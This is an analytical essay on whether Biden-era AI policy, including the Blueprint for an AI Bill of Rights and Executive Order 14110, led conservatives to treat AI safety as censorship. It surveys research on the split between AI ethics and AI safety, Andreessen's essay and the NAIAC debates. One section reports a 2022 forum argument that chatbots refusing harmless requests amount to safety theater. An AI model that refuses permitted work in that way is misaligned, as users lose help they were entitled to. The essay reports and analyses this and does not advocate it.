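# Did Biden-era AI policy invite conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship?

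## The two arguments and what would decide between them

Between 2022 and 2024, the Biden administration and the large American AI companies used the word "safety" for efforts to stop software from discriminating, rules on what a chatbot may say or draw, and precautions against the most capable models helping somebody cause mass death. Many conservatives came to see all three as a single project of censorship.

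There are two competing explanations for conflation, the habit of treating work on catastrophic dangers as if it were content moderation or equity policy. According to the bundling argument, Biden officials and the companies really did merge distinct agendas, so critics who saw a single project were describing it accurately. According to the erasure argument, the distinctions were visible and the critics knowingly ignored them.

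### Three agendas under one word

Equity provisions are rules or guidance that aim to stop AI from disadvantaging people by race, sex or another protected trait. The usual example is a bank's loan model, trained on decades of past lending, that rejects applicants from one group who would have repaid as reliably as anyone else. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this line of work to critical theory, the social study of technology and applied ethics. Since 2018 it has had two main conferences of its own, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency.

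Content harms come from the words or images a system produces, such as misinformation, hate speech, sexual imagery, or deepfakes like a fake nude photograph of a real woman that a former partner shares. Internet companies dealt with such material long before chatbots, through "trust and safety" teams that write and enforce rules on content and abuse. Conservatives who had lost posts or accounts to those teams already associated the word "safety" with content moderation.

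Frontier risk, or catastrophic risk, is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, including help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. One example would be a model that guides a person with modest laboratory skills through making a dangerous pathogen. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the worry to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it into an argument about human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, set out a research agenda for engineers, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, shaped much of the field's direction.

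Equity and content harms overlap. A sexual deepfake is a content harm, but most victims are women, and some researchers would also class it as an equity issue. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts research papers by the risk they address and puts discrimination, exclusion and toxicity under a single heading. Equity and content harms were already linked before any official dealt with them. It is harder to explain how frontier risk came to be grouped with them.

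### Whether the researchers were one community

Officials who covered bias and catastrophe in one document merged two fields only if researchers on those subjects had been separate beforehand. Most testimony from before 2023 suggests they were. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described "presentist" and "futurist" factions among AI experts. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, found "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one working on privacy and algorithmic bias and the other on superhuman machines, though they thought it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described the split for Vox's general readers in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

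In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) warned that dividing researchers into two camps was too simple. They argued that researchers differed in how advanced the systems they studied were, how far ahead they looked, how much uncertainty they would tolerate, and how extreme a harm had to be before it took priority. Their own paper is a small piece of evidence for this, because Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre known for its interest in extreme risks, but she and Whittlestone presented the paper at one of the two conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count as ethics venues.

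Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove false matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Roytburg and Miller labeled each author based on the papers that person had written. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the set.

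In that network, 83.1% of links joined authors from the same field, compared with about half if links were drawn at random between groups of these sizes. The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation, because it exactly matches the percentages for each field (73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics) if every link to a mixed author is left out. The sharp gap is therefore between authors classed only in safety and those classed only in ethics, while mixed authors made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. A single stray keyword could make an author mixed, so that share doesn't show that half of these people worked on both problems.

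Other measures suggest a milder divide. A safety author is within five co-authorship links of an ethics author in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But shuffled labels gave 52.9%, so most of that concentration seems to be an ordinary feature of co-author networks. The 83.1% also describes the period after ChatGPT more than the period before it, because only 2,115 of the papers, about a third, come from 2020 to 2022, according to the yearly counts that Roytburg and Miller published in 2026.

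Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the text of papers instead of their author lists. They had a language model score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025, on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. About 95.4% scored low on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Any pair of technical specialisms would look somewhat like this, since a paper on a narrow engineering problem has no reason to discuss neighbouring fields. Both studies count much ordinary robustness engineering as "safety", and neither measures the companies' trust and safety teams.

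Some people reject the premise. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe AI ethics and AI safety as "two overlapping communities". A 2023 post from the ethics side, excerpted by OODA Loop, calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical, and the word does imply that the two were once united. On balance, the evidence suggests they were two research communities that had some exchange but did not much like each other.

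An intelligent outsider could easily miss the distinction between AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were nearly synonymous. A columnist or a senator's aide could make the same mistake.

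### The arguments at full strength

The bundling argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. On Wang's reading, Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, used "safety" for everything from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity. Chen notes in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" two days after Biden signed the order. A reader who rejects the order's equity provisions, and sees officials call them "safety", has less reason to believe that the word refers to a real danger elsewhere in the order. AIER, a free-market research institute, published something close to this inference within the week. Its writer argued that very little of the order had to do with national defence and that the talk of serious risk was boilerplate.

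The reaction was also foreseeable. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported a worry from a March 2024 meeting of a committee that advises the White House. One attendee feared that conservatives would hear "AI safety" as "woke AI" if the label covered both content moderation and bioweapons. Conservatives use "woke" as a term of abuse for left-wing views on race and sex.

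Defenders of the erasure argument can argue from the same order that even a hostile reader could quickly tell its safety provisions from its equity provisions. Two days after the signing, a writer for the conservative site RedState (2023) treated safety standards as the centre of the order, reported that developers of high-risk systems would have to share test results, and objected most sharply to the section on equity and civil rights. Yet sixteen months later, MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025) listed the whole order among 57 Biden "censorship initiatives". The entry describes the US AI Safety Institute, the new federal testing body, as a means of restricting what information AI gives out, and does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

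A third position is that both arguments are partly true. David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, takes roughly this view in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He accuses the Trump administration and technology interests of conflating safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He adds that early safety work on language models made this easier, because racial and gender bias were among its major targets. He also holds his own side partly responsible for the term's vagueness. He says that around 2015, people who feared extinction adopted "AI safety" partly because the phrase also covered things like self-driving cars that do not crash, which made their concern look respectable. If he is right, the term was already vague when the Biden administration broadened it further.

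### Fact, cause and intent

The dispute combines three questions that need different evidence: whether anyone merged the agendas, whether that merger led conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship, and whether those critics knew the two were different.

Whether the two subjects were "merged" is hard to settle because the word can describe several arrangements. Officials may put both subjects in one document under separate headings, define one word to cover both, or give both to one office with one budget and one staff. They may also write a single legal duty that a developer can meet only by dealing with both. Such a duty would be a full merger, whereas separate headings are normal in most long laws. The relevant evidence is the wording of the texts, the division of duties among agencies, and the staff and budgets of the institutes and company teams.

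On cause, timing is the natural place to begin. The main dates are these:

- October 2022: the White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Biden signs an order on racial equity with a clause on AI.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes.
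- February 2024: Google suspends its Gemini model's pictures of people.
- April 2024: senators introduce a bill to authorize the US institute.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: Trump signs an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

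The accusation of "woke" AI is older than Executive Order 14110. BizPac Review's *Alarm bells ring when critics uncover hidden ‘woke’ AI provision* (2023) appeared eight months earlier, in response to the February equity order, and National Review's *Biden’s Equity Mandate for AI* attacked an AI clause on the same grounds. Both pieces criticized actual equity policy, so neither is a case of conflation, but they show that the charge was already available to use against later AI policy. The bundling argument is stronger if critics applied the charge to weapons testing only after October 2023 and cited the bundled text when they did. It is weaker if they said the same of measures that dealt with frontier risk alone.

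Possible rival causes are older anger at social media moderation, some companies' wish to escape regulation, and the AI products themselves. The Federalist (2024), for instance, linked the order to Google's Gemini through a Google paper that cited it, so company practice was part of its case against the government.

Another test is whether conservative hostility to AI safety fell after officials separated it from equity and content policy. A drop would strongly support the bundling argument, while continued hostility would be weaker evidence against it, because a bad reputation can outlast its cause.

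Intent is the most difficult of the three to establish. A critic who treats the different meanings of AI safety as one may not know they differ, may know but not believe in one of them, or may know and ignore the difference. Only the last kind of critic fits the erasure argument. Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and frequent opponent of content moderation, acknowledged the distinction. He told Albergotti that there was "obviously" a difference between preventing extinction and diversifying generated pictures, and he blamed the "purposeful confusion" on people with a diversity agenda. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* recounts the catastrophic-risk case for the AI company Anthropic before dismissing it as a story told around a content filter, which looks more like disbelief than concealment. The MRC entry lists OpenAI among Google's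 "open source" competitors, although OpenAI kept its leading models closed. Errors of that kind suggest that the writer had not looked closely, and they weaken the case for deliberate erasure there.

Critics' private motives rarely come to light, so the best evidence is which provisions they tried to delete and which they left. A legislator who strikes the equity clauses from a bill but keeps the weapons testing can tell the two apart. If the same legislator then calls the whole bill censorship, that gives some support to the charge that critics erased the distinction. Wholesale repeal is weaker evidence, because someone who hates one part of a policy and someone who cannot tell the parts apart would both vote for it.

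## The dispute over the word "safety", 2022 to 2024

### A warning from inside the field

Some people who feared catastrophic risk anticipated the problem early. On 23 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer Yitz (2022) posted *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage* on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in human extinction from AI. The post was about text and image generators that refuse harmless requests and show a notice about sensitive content. Companies presented these refusals as care for the user, but Yitz suspected the companies mostly wanted to avoid liability.

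Yitz argued in part against censorship in general, and also argued that a filter between the model and the user hides a bad output without changing the model that produced it, so the model looks safer than it is. The post is relevant to the later dispute because Yitz also argued that if companies called content filters "AI safety", people who disliked the filters would dismiss the whole field, including researchers who worked on extinction. Yitz partly blamed the field itself. Many people saw OpenAI as its leading representative, and OpenAI's best-known safety measures were the gradual release of GPT-2, an early language model, and a ban on using its image generator DALL-E to make or edit realistic faces. The post does not mention the Biden administration, whose Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came out the following month.

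Yitz offered thin evidence that the damage had begun. He cited five tweets, picked more or less at random from a search for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". One commenter pointed out that none had reached 1,000 likes. Another, Ben Pace, thought the forum should ignore what people on Twitter said about it. Yitz answered that politicians and business leaders would have good reason to stay away if Silicon Valley decided that "AI ethicists are mainly partisan, paternalistic censors".

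In the highest-rated comment, a user called Raemon said they had recently learned that platforms such as YouTube already used "safety" as a term of art for issues like pornography and racism. Raemon thought the two uses of the word had overlapped by accident, and that some newcomers to the field had then blurred them further, either out of confusion or because a near-term version of the problem seemed more tractable or more "politically expedient". Raemon advised people to stop using "safety" for extinction risk. Another commenter suggested "security", the word Britain's institute adopted in 2025.

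Commenters also gave a technical reason for grouping the two subjects. The user ChristianKl suggested that researchers who learn how to stop a model from making pornography might also learn how to stop it from doing other things its developers don't want. Another user had heard the same argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team. Daniel Paleka disagreed, at least about filters, because researchers working on extinction risk already assumed that filtering outputs would not solve their problem. Still, a company could have had an engineering motive for putting both kinds of work in one team.

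Paleka also doubted that the confusion mattered. He asked who, among people whose opinions would ever count, understood both kinds of safety work, disliked content filtering, sympathised with the work on extinction, and still conflated the two. It is hard to name anyone who fits. Mike Solana, the critic of content moderation who later spoke to Albergotti, doesn't, because he kept the two apart. But Paleka's question doesn't cover people who never learn that there are two kinds of safety work, and a busy legislator could easily be one of them.

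One of Yitz's remedies might have made the suspicion worse. Yitz advised developers to remove sensitive material from a model's training data where they could, reasoning that users resent a visible refusal more than a gap they never notice. Pace described this as advice on how to get censorship past people, and said that anyone who censors should do it openly. Critics who believed that "safety" was a cover for hidden speech control would have agreed with Pace.

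### Andreessen's essay and its timing

Less than nine months later, Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley venture capitalist, published a view close to the one Yitz had feared. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he sorted fears about AI into five kinds: that it would kill everyone, ruin society through harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejected all but the last.

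He called the fear of extinction a category error, since a machine is not alive, has no goals, and will no more come to life than a toaster. He added that believers offered no testable hypothesis and behaved like an apocalyptic cult. He made the comparison with social media moderation only when discussing harmful content. He accepted that any platform will restrict some material, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, but objected that once a system for restricting the worst content exists, government agencies and activists demand that it cover more and more. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thought the fight over its outputs would matter far more than the fight over social media.

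Andreessen plainly knew that there were two groups with different concerns. He wrote that worry about harmful content was fairly recent, and that it had branched off from the older AI risk movement and partly taken it over. He noted that the original safety people disliked this, and that some now wanted to call their own subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that Andreessen's essay conflates worries about extinction with worries about harmful content. Alan Jacobs, who published a printout of it with critical notes in the margin, made a similar complaint. He doubted that the people worried about AI were the same people who wanted speech codes on social media, and he observed that Eliezer Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". The charge looks unfair at first, because the essay deals with extinction and harmful content under separate headings.

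It is much stronger where Andreessen discusses the word "alignment". He told readers that people who feared extinction used the term "AI safety", while people who worried about societal harms used "AI alignment". David Krueger, who worked in the field at the time, gives nearly the opposite history in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. By his account, people who feared extinction took up "alignment" because "safety" had become too broad, and used it for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system under control. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "alignment" as the more specific term. Andreessen's own passage on alignment with human values links to a page of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk. A reader who trusted him would conclude that research on controlling superhuman machines was a branch of speech policing.

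Andreessen's mistake was understandable, however, because usage was shifting. On 6 June 2023, the day his essay appeared, Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House work on the Blueprint, opened a panel on AI policy at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to an attendee's unofficial notes, *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023), she spoke often of "alignment" and listed worker experience, discrimination and misinformation among the risks.

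In October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Andreessen grouped together "existential risk" and "trust and safety", which he had distinguished in June. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage in which he listed both, along with "tech ethics", among the names of a single sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". This comes closer to the erasure argument than anything else he wrote that year. But his list also included sustainability and stakeholder capitalism, and he accused all of these causes of hostility to growth, which is a looser charge than calling them all censorship.

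The June essay appeared almost five months before Executive Order 14110, so the order cannot have prompted it. Conservatives were already making the accusation. Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that conservative commentators saw the controls on chatbots as left-wing, and that Elon Musk had complained about "training A.I. to be woke". By then, OpenAI was blocking ChatGPT's answers to prompts focused on hateful, violent or adult content, and any user could run into those limits.

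Andreessen could still have been reacting in part to Biden policy. When he wrote, the Blueprint was eight months old, and the February 2023 equity order, which had a clause on AI, was almost four months old. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in the capital, so he was responding to policy talk of some kind. But his discussion of harmful content links to no Biden document on AI, only to the Twitter Files, which are internal company records about moderation, and a letter from Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee. Gordon noticed that he gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. He was drawing on social media, where he believed governments had pressed companies to suppress speech. If that grievance drove him, the government's conduct could have contributed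 to the conflation of AI safety with censorship before it had much of an AI policy.

Although the idea predates the order, the order could have spread it, or given people who already held it an official text to cite. One investor's opinion in June 2023 cannot explain why legislators and their staff came to share it.

### The case for a broad definition

The month after Andreessen's essay, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued for broadening the field of AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They wrote that governments and companies were turning to the field for answers that its mainly technical agenda could not supply. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying an AI system's risks as part of the larger system of people and institutions around it. For instance,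 a chatbot that writes a flawless phishing email has made no technical error, and the harm depends on who asked for the email and who receives it.

Vice President Kamala Harris took a similarly broad position in London that November. By early 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside advisers to the president, was considering the definition itself. Its members then included executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In its agenda for 5 March, NAIAC (2024) gave the meeting's primary purpose as examining "the concept of 'AI safety'". Fifteen experts spoke, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the most capable models. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone from the Future of Life Institute was listed as a speaker.

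NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (May 2024) called AI safety "expansive" and included both bias and discrimination and the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophe. Its best example is a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. That bias could kill someone, so any sensible definition of safety would include it. Most equity cases are less clearly about safety. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan does real harm, but few people would call it a safety failure.

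NAIAC also recommended that the US AI Safety Institute take a broad view of its subject and cover "relatively low-capability" decision systems as well as frontier models. The committee could only advise, and its recommendation implies that the institute's scope was still unsettled.

### The objections in March 2024

Three days after the meeting, Albergotti reported the dispute for the news site Semafor. The anonymous attendee who warned about "woke AI" said the reason was that content moderation was inherently political, while preventing bioweapons was not. One unnamed person's view is weak evidence of what the committee or the White House expected. The warning was also less of a prediction than Yitz's, because Google's Gemini had already caused an uproar with its pictures of Black founding fathers.

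Yudkowsky wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. He thought it usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes", and people worried about the release of powerful open models to say that. He guessed that "safety" already covered nearly as much as it could. Solana, who was outside the field, blamed diversity advocates for the confusion and thought it lasted because they were "very good at navigating bureaucracies".

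Albergotti took their side. He asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. He argued that no agency could do all that well, and that staff who guard against bioweapons should not also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of generated pictures. His argument is about the division of labour as well as vocabulary. A government could use "safety" for all these things and still give each to a different agency, as the US already does with discrimination and workplace accidents.

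Nelson took the opposing view, telling Albergotti that academic researchers had first defined the problem of safe algorithms, that trust and safety teams at technology companies had built on their work, and that this foundational work had "always included a broad definition of safety". In her account, Britain had departed from that definition when its new institute tried to narrow the subject to technical problems with future advanced systems. Harris's speech had made clear that the American approach was broader. Nelson's examples were young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, all of which she said had some support in both parties. She did not mention race, hate speech or misinformation, the topics that had made conservatives suspicious.

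### Was safety always broad?

Nelson was right about the word "safety" inside technology companies, and Raemon had made the same observation in 2022. Nelson's claim is much weaker for "AI safety" as the name of a research field. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes that field as having formed around fears that AI could become capable of endangering humanity. Albergotti likewise found that, for most of the past decade, the people who used the term were a small group concerned with catastrophe.

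Like Nelson, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broad definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They concede that safety researchers have worked with a narrower concept than the one they believe they use. Many would accept the broad definition if asked, but in practice they have treated bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or as outside the field.

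That distinction explains much of the disagreement, because both sides can find support in the same texts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda, defined its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real AI systems, a definition that could easily cover a discriminatory loan model. Later papers were more specialised. Only 9.5% of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's set matched keywords from both safety and ethics.

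Nelson's earlier writing is also hard to reconcile with her account. In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson called AI safety a "young research program" and complained that companies were investing in it while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with existing harms. That complaint makes sense only if AI safety and trust and safety were different things. Nelson might reply that her 2024 remark concerned the older effort to make algorithms safe, whatever people called it, and that the technical researchers had claimed the name for a narrower subject. Even so, applying the name "AI safety" to the older effort broadened the term.

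Her claim about policy is better supported, because a vice president's speech is a statement of policy. But a speech from November 2023 cannot show that the term had always been broad. Her claim also supports the bundling argument, because she had led work on the Blueprint and was defending the label's breadth as official policy.

### Yudkowsky's guess about motive

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias were scornful of extinction risk. His "guess" about why "safety" was defined so broadly was that they wanted to broaden every word for work on preventing extinction, in order to kill that work.

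Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among ethics researchers, that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Someone who believes this has a motive to seek a share of whatever funding goes to "safety". Lazar and Nelson's complaint about company spending is consistent with that motive. So is NAIAC's finding, based on statements by two of its speakers, that the evidence for catastrophic risk was "for now, largely speculative".

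Advocates could want a share of the money without wanting to end the work, and most of their proposals still covered catastrophic risk. NAIAC asked for preparation against weapons of mass destruction and warned against concentrating on any single kind of risk. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which cites Lazar and Nelson, proposes to "extend" AI safety to fairness and human rights and includes the risks of a potential superintelligence. Notes from Nelson's panel in June 2023 also put extinction on her list of risks, but they are one audience member's rough notes and therefore weak evidence. These sources do not support Yudkowsky's guess as applied to Nelson or the committee, though it may be true of some researchers who never published a proposal.

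He also left out his own side's part in broadening the term, which Krueger dates to around 2015. A broad definition could weaken work on extinction even if all its supporters meant well, because a fixed budget spread over more subjects leaves less for each. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer that each project should compete for that money on its merits, however the field is defined.

### Later accounts

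Some later writers accept part of each explanation. Krueger, for example, faults both the Trump administration and his own field. He doesn't know how well the administration's tactic worked, but he thinks the discussion of AI safety "isn't too poisoned" and says one consequence was some rebranding as "AI security". He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives. If so, conservatives had their own reason to want work on bias, and it need not have been a left-wing issue.

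From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, which is critical of the movement, puts more of the responsibility on campaigners against extinction risk. It describes the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable models, as the start of a "new cultural fusion". It says effective altruists entered that fight with arguments about extinction and came out of it using familiar arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics. If so, the White House had no part in this form of bundling. Advocates who need votes often borrow arguments that legislators already accept. In 2022, a commenter on Yitz's post suggested that people who wanted to slow AI down could win strong legislation by playing up public outrage over offensive outputs, though he warned that the resulting rules would favour large companies.

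The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, grants in its accusation of thought control that some people in the field sincerely want protection from a runaway superintelligence. But it argues that these "doomers" give "intellectual cover for the censorship crowd", because a company that only wants to control what its chatbot may say looks moderate next to somebody who demands a halt to all advanced AI. Andreessen had made a similar argument in 2023, when he compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition and self-interested AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from it.

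This kind of argument is a claim about political effect, so a person can make it without confusing extinction research with content moderation. Evidence could support it, for example if companies had cited the fear of extinction to defend their rules on speech. The Dossier article contains no such example. Its evidence is mostly about how chatbots handle questions on climate, elections and transgender people, and the article never mentions Executive Order 14110 or the US AI Safety Institute.

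## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110

Unlike The Dossier's accusation, the bundling argument depends on what the Biden administration's documents contain. The earlier of the two main ones is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The office, which advises the president on science, published it in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. It has five principles:

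- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and developers should design and use them "in an equitable way".
- People should have built-in protection against abusive data practices and a say in how others use their data.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.
- People should be able to opt out in favour of a human being, where appropriate, and to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

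A disclaimer near the front of the Blueprint describes it as "non-binding" and says it is not US government policy. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that senior officials expected enforcement sector by sector. For example, the health department might look at AI in health care, while the housing department might investigate algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. Since the Blueprint created no legal duties, both departments would have had to rely on laws they already enforced.

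The principles covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and the office noted that even unsophisticated tools can do harm. A simple formula for screening tenants would qualify if a landlord used it to turn people away. Frontier risk depends on a model's capabilities, so an official who worried about it would watch a very different set of systems.

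### What "safe" meant in the Blueprint

"Safe" in the Blueprint means roughly what it means for a car or a medicine. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted developers to test a system before release, compare it with the human procedures it would replace, monitor it afterwards, and be willing not to release it. The first example of an unsafe system is a model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and caused "alert fatigue" with false alarms. In another example, cameras in delivery vans cost drivers a bonus when other cars cut them off. In a third, police software kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited, because its predictions drew on their earlier arrests.

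Two of the examples concern content. One is software that makes fake nude pictures of real people, which the office said harms women disproportionately. The other is an automated moderation system on social media that silenced Black people who had quoted racist messages to criticise them. Conservatives were making a similar complaint, that social media companies removed legitimate speech. The office also worried that biased software could lead platforms to block a comment such as "I'm gay" before anyone saw it, and it listed freedom of speech among the rights that needed protection. These passages make the Blueprint poor evidence of a censorship project.

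Critics were right, however, that the equity agenda was real. The office wanted protections that went beyond existing anti-discrimination law, to "ensure equity for underserved communities" even where no legal protection clearly applied. Its list of those communities was broader than caricatures of it suggest, and included religious minorities, older adults and people in rural areas. But a conservative who thinks the law should only forbid discrimination had a substantive disagreement with the text.

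The office also tied equity to safety. It called equity assessment "a core part of the goals" of the consultation in a safety review, and it wanted a developer's safety report to give error rates for each demographic group. A company could not follow the Blueprint's safety advice without doing some equity work. Because the advice was not law, it did not fully merge the two subjects.

Frontier risk does not appear in the Blueprint's five principles, its definitions or its chapter on safe systems. The office recognised that national security and defence needed "alternative, compatible safeguards" and pointed to existing Pentagon and intelligence policies for them. The Blueprint therefore combined equity with ordinary product safety and some content harms, which researchers already treated as related. A critic who called it an equity document was right, and could not have been conflating equity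 with work on catastrophic risk, because the Blueprint contained none.

### First reactions to the Blueprint

Supporters saw the Blueprint the same way. In its launch statement, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked people to write to a mailbox named "ai-equity" about their use of the Blueprint. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* collected early praise from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. ReNika Moore, who directed the American Civil Liberties Union's racial justice program, called the principles an important step and wanted no loopholes. These organisations work on civil rights and privacy, and none is known for work on the risk of human extinction from AI.

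An early Republican objection to the Blueprint concerned who set AI policy and how officials defined AI. In January 2023, Frank Lucas and James Comer, who chaired the House science and oversight committees, complained to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the document sent conflicting messages about federal AI policy. Congress had already told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risk, and the chairmen wanted to know how the two fit together. The attacks on "woke" AI in BizPac Review and National Review came later and targeted the equity order Biden signed that February.

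### How the order divides its subjects

A year after the Blueprint, Biden signed the far larger *Executive Order 14110* (2023), titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Its opening paragraph lists the dangers of irresponsible use in one sentence: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Wang says "safety" in the order stretched from civil rights to biosecurity, which is a fair reading of the title and that paragraph.

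After the introduction, however, the administration separated its subjects under eight principles, each with its own section. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, counts the requirements in each section. The last column of the table below shows where each of the three agendas appears.

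| Section | Subject | Requirements | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | 27 | Frontier risk, cybersecurity and some content harms |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | 21 | Mostly none of the three |
| 6 | Workers | 4 | Mostly none of the three |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | 9 | Equity |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 9 | Product safety, with some equity |
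| 9 | Privacy | 6 | None of the three |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | 29 | Management and hiring, with some equity and content harms |
| 11 | International leadership | 6 | Mostly none of the three |

The counts add up to 111, with safety and security making up about a quarter of the total and equity 8%. These shares are a rough guide at best, because Harris and Jaikaran left out tasks that Biden only encouraged independent regulators to take on, and counted a single meeting the same as a new reporting regime. The equity figure is also too low, because equity language appears in other sections. Section 8, for instance, required a health department task force to plan for "equity principles" in medical AI.

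Even so, the counts help to test AIER's early charge of boilerplate. Its writer was right that most of the order had little to do with national defence. The largest block was about running the government, and just over half of that concerned recruiting and training staff. But section 4 contained many deadlines and named officials, which boilerplate usually lacks.

Some of those provisions had no plausible connection with speech. Section 4.4 addressed the risk that someone might make a dangerous virus by ordering pieces of its genetic material from a commercial supplier. The Biden administration told the White House science office to write a framework under which suppliers would screen the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund life sciences research would then require grantees to buy only from suppliers who followed it. The section also called for an assessment of whether AI could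 help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for a study of biosecurity by the National Academies.

### Two definitions

The order's definitions separate safety from discrimination less clearly than its headings do. It defines "AI red-teaming" as structured testing to find flaws in a system, usually by people who behave like attackers. Its examples of flaws are "harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system, unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks from misuse. Under this definition, red-teaming includes both showing that a chatbot writes weaker job references for women and getting it to explain how to grow anthrax.

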